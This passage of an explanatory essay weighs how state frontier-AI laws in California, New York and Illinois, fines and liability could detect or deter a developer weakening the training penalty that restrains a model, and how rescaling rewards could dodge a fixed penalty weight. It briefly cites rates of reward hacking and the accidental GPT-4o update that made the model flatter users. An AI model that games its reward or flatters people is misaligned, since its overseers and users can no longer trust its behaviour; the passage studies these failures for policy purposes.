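Three American states have turned some of these practices into law. According to GovAI, the laws in California and New York built on company frameworks. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for the Illinois audits, on the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements | Could it reveal a weaker penalty? |
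|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | If the framework describes the penalty or an employee reports the change |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | If the framework describes the penalty |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | If the auditors examine training settings |

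None of these requirements sets a minimum penalty or obliges a developer to publish its training settings. A framework can satisfy a disclosure rule without giving that much detail. OpenAI, for example, wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices match California's law and the European Union's code of practice. It is organised around broad areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

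Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, and they describe the event. An investigator might trace the event to a weaker penalty, but a penalty against rare disasters could stay too weak for years before an incident occurred.

Whistleblower protection could work earlier, because an engineer who knew the company had weakened a penalty could report it before any harm occurred. The engineer would have to recognise the change as dangerous, though, and it might look like routine tuning that raised every score. The Illinois audits are the most promising of these measures because an auditor can ask for records, but an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework has little reason to look for a penalty the framework never mentions.

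The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or at most 0.2% of that revenue. If a developer's framework promised a strict pessimism penalty and the state caught one breach in ten, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $100,000. A developer that cared only about money would break the promise if it gained more than that. Bad publicity and harsher treatment of repeat offenders would strengthen the deterrent, but nobody can say by how much.

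### Why fixing the weight would not be enough

A future law could go further and set the penalty weight, but a developer could obey it and still remove most of the restraint. With a KL penalty, doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. In the earlier example of a rare hack, a developer that had to keep β at 0.1 could raise the share of hacks from 2.4% to 15% this way. It could also reset the reference model more often, or add a reward that counteracts the penalty, as OpenAI did by accident with GPT-4o.

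A regulator could instead limit how far the finished model may move from a named reference model, measured on a fixed set of questions. That would stop a developer from evading the rule by rescaling rewards or resetting the reference. But the limit would still measure how much the model has changed, not how dangerous it is. Testing the model's behaviour directly avoids that problem for harms that testers can provoke, though it could still miss rare harms.

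Liability doesn't require anyone to know the weight. If a developer had to pay for the harm its models cause, it would have a reason to choose a suitable penalty itself, and to replace it with any better safeguard. Victims can already sue under existing law, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues say it is uncertain whether that law suits general-purpose AI. Several parties share responsibility, including the model's developer, the company that builds a product on it and the user. Harm can also be hard to trace to a particular design choice, especially as developers keep much of the relevant information private.

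The GPT-4o update shows how hard tracing can be even with that information. OpenAI had all its own training records and an obvious fault to explain, but it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have contributed. A court would have to decide, possibly years later and from whatever records the company had kept, whether one weaker penalty among many adjustments had caused a single accident.
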